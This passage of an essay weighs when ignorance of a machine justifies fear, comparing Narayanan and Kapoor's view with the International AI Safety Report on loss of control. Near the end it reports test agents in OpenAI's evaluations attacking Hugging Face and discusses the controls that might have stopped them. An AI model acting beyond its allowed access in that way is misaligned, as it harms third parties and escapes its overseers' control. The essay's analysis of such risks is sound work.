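They clarified their position in a September 2025 guide to the essay, where they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development and escapes human control. In November 2025, they wrote a joint article with its main authors. The two groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI must not control critical systems, and that a very powerful general AI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about how likely such a deployment is.

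*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues led by Stephan Rabanser, measured how consistently agents behave when someone repeats or slightly changes a task. Large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast, since businesses will be slow to hand important work to an unreliable agent. But agents also do not yet have the kind of record that allows doctors to prescribe lithium without an explanation of how it works.

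The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes loss of control more seriously without predicting it. It concludes that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also describes a dilemma for governments. If they act early, their measures may prove useless, and if they wait for firm evidence, it may arrive too late. Wiener had the same problem in mind when he wrote about criticism that comes too late to be relevant.

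### When ignorance is a reason for fear

Failing to understand a machine is a good reason to fear it if three conditions hold together:

- The machine could do great harm.
- Nothing else, such as a long record in similar use, shows that it is reliable.
- People could not correct or stop it in time.

If any of the three conditions is missing, not understanding something matters much less. Samuel's checkers program could do no harm. Lithium has a record of use in patients. A programmer can usually undo a bad change to a company's software once somebody notices it. Nobody can undo a bombing, so Weizenbaum's target selection programs probably met all three conditions.

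It also matters who lacks the understanding. A passenger's ignorance of aerodynamics is no reason to fear flying, because the people who build and maintain the aircraft know enough to keep it safe. If they understood it as little as the passenger does, the three conditions would be much closer to being met. An admission like Amodei's, from the head of a company that builds the systems, is therefore a better reason for people to worry than their own confusion.

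Narayanan and Kapoor and the *International AI Safety Report* could both accept these conditions. They differ over whether AI meets them.

| Condition | Narayanan and Kapoor | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Great possible harm | Depends on how much power people give the system, which they can limit | Possible if abilities keep growing, though experts dispute the likelihood |
| No other evidence of reliability | Organisations will want such evidence before they use AI where mistakes are dangerous | Tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in use |
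| No means of correction | Ordinary engineering provides many | Safeguards are improving, but each can fail, so developers should combine several |

Each side of the argument about reliability is right about different systems. A hospital can test a scan-reading program on thousands of patients and compare the results with their eventual diagnoses. A general-purpose agent has no fixed task, so its developers cannot easily decide what would count as a representative test.

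The dispute about correction is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, banks and power stations, which can refuse to use a system until it has proved reliable. It is less persuasive for AI companies' work with unreleased models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own tests and no customer had adopted them. The engineering controls they list do apply there. Stricter limits on internet access and an alarm that stopped the run automatically would probably have prevented much of the damage, and neither requires anyone to understand the model's weights. But this fear is unreasonable only if companies have such controls and the controls work faster than the agents do, and outsiders can seldom check either condition.
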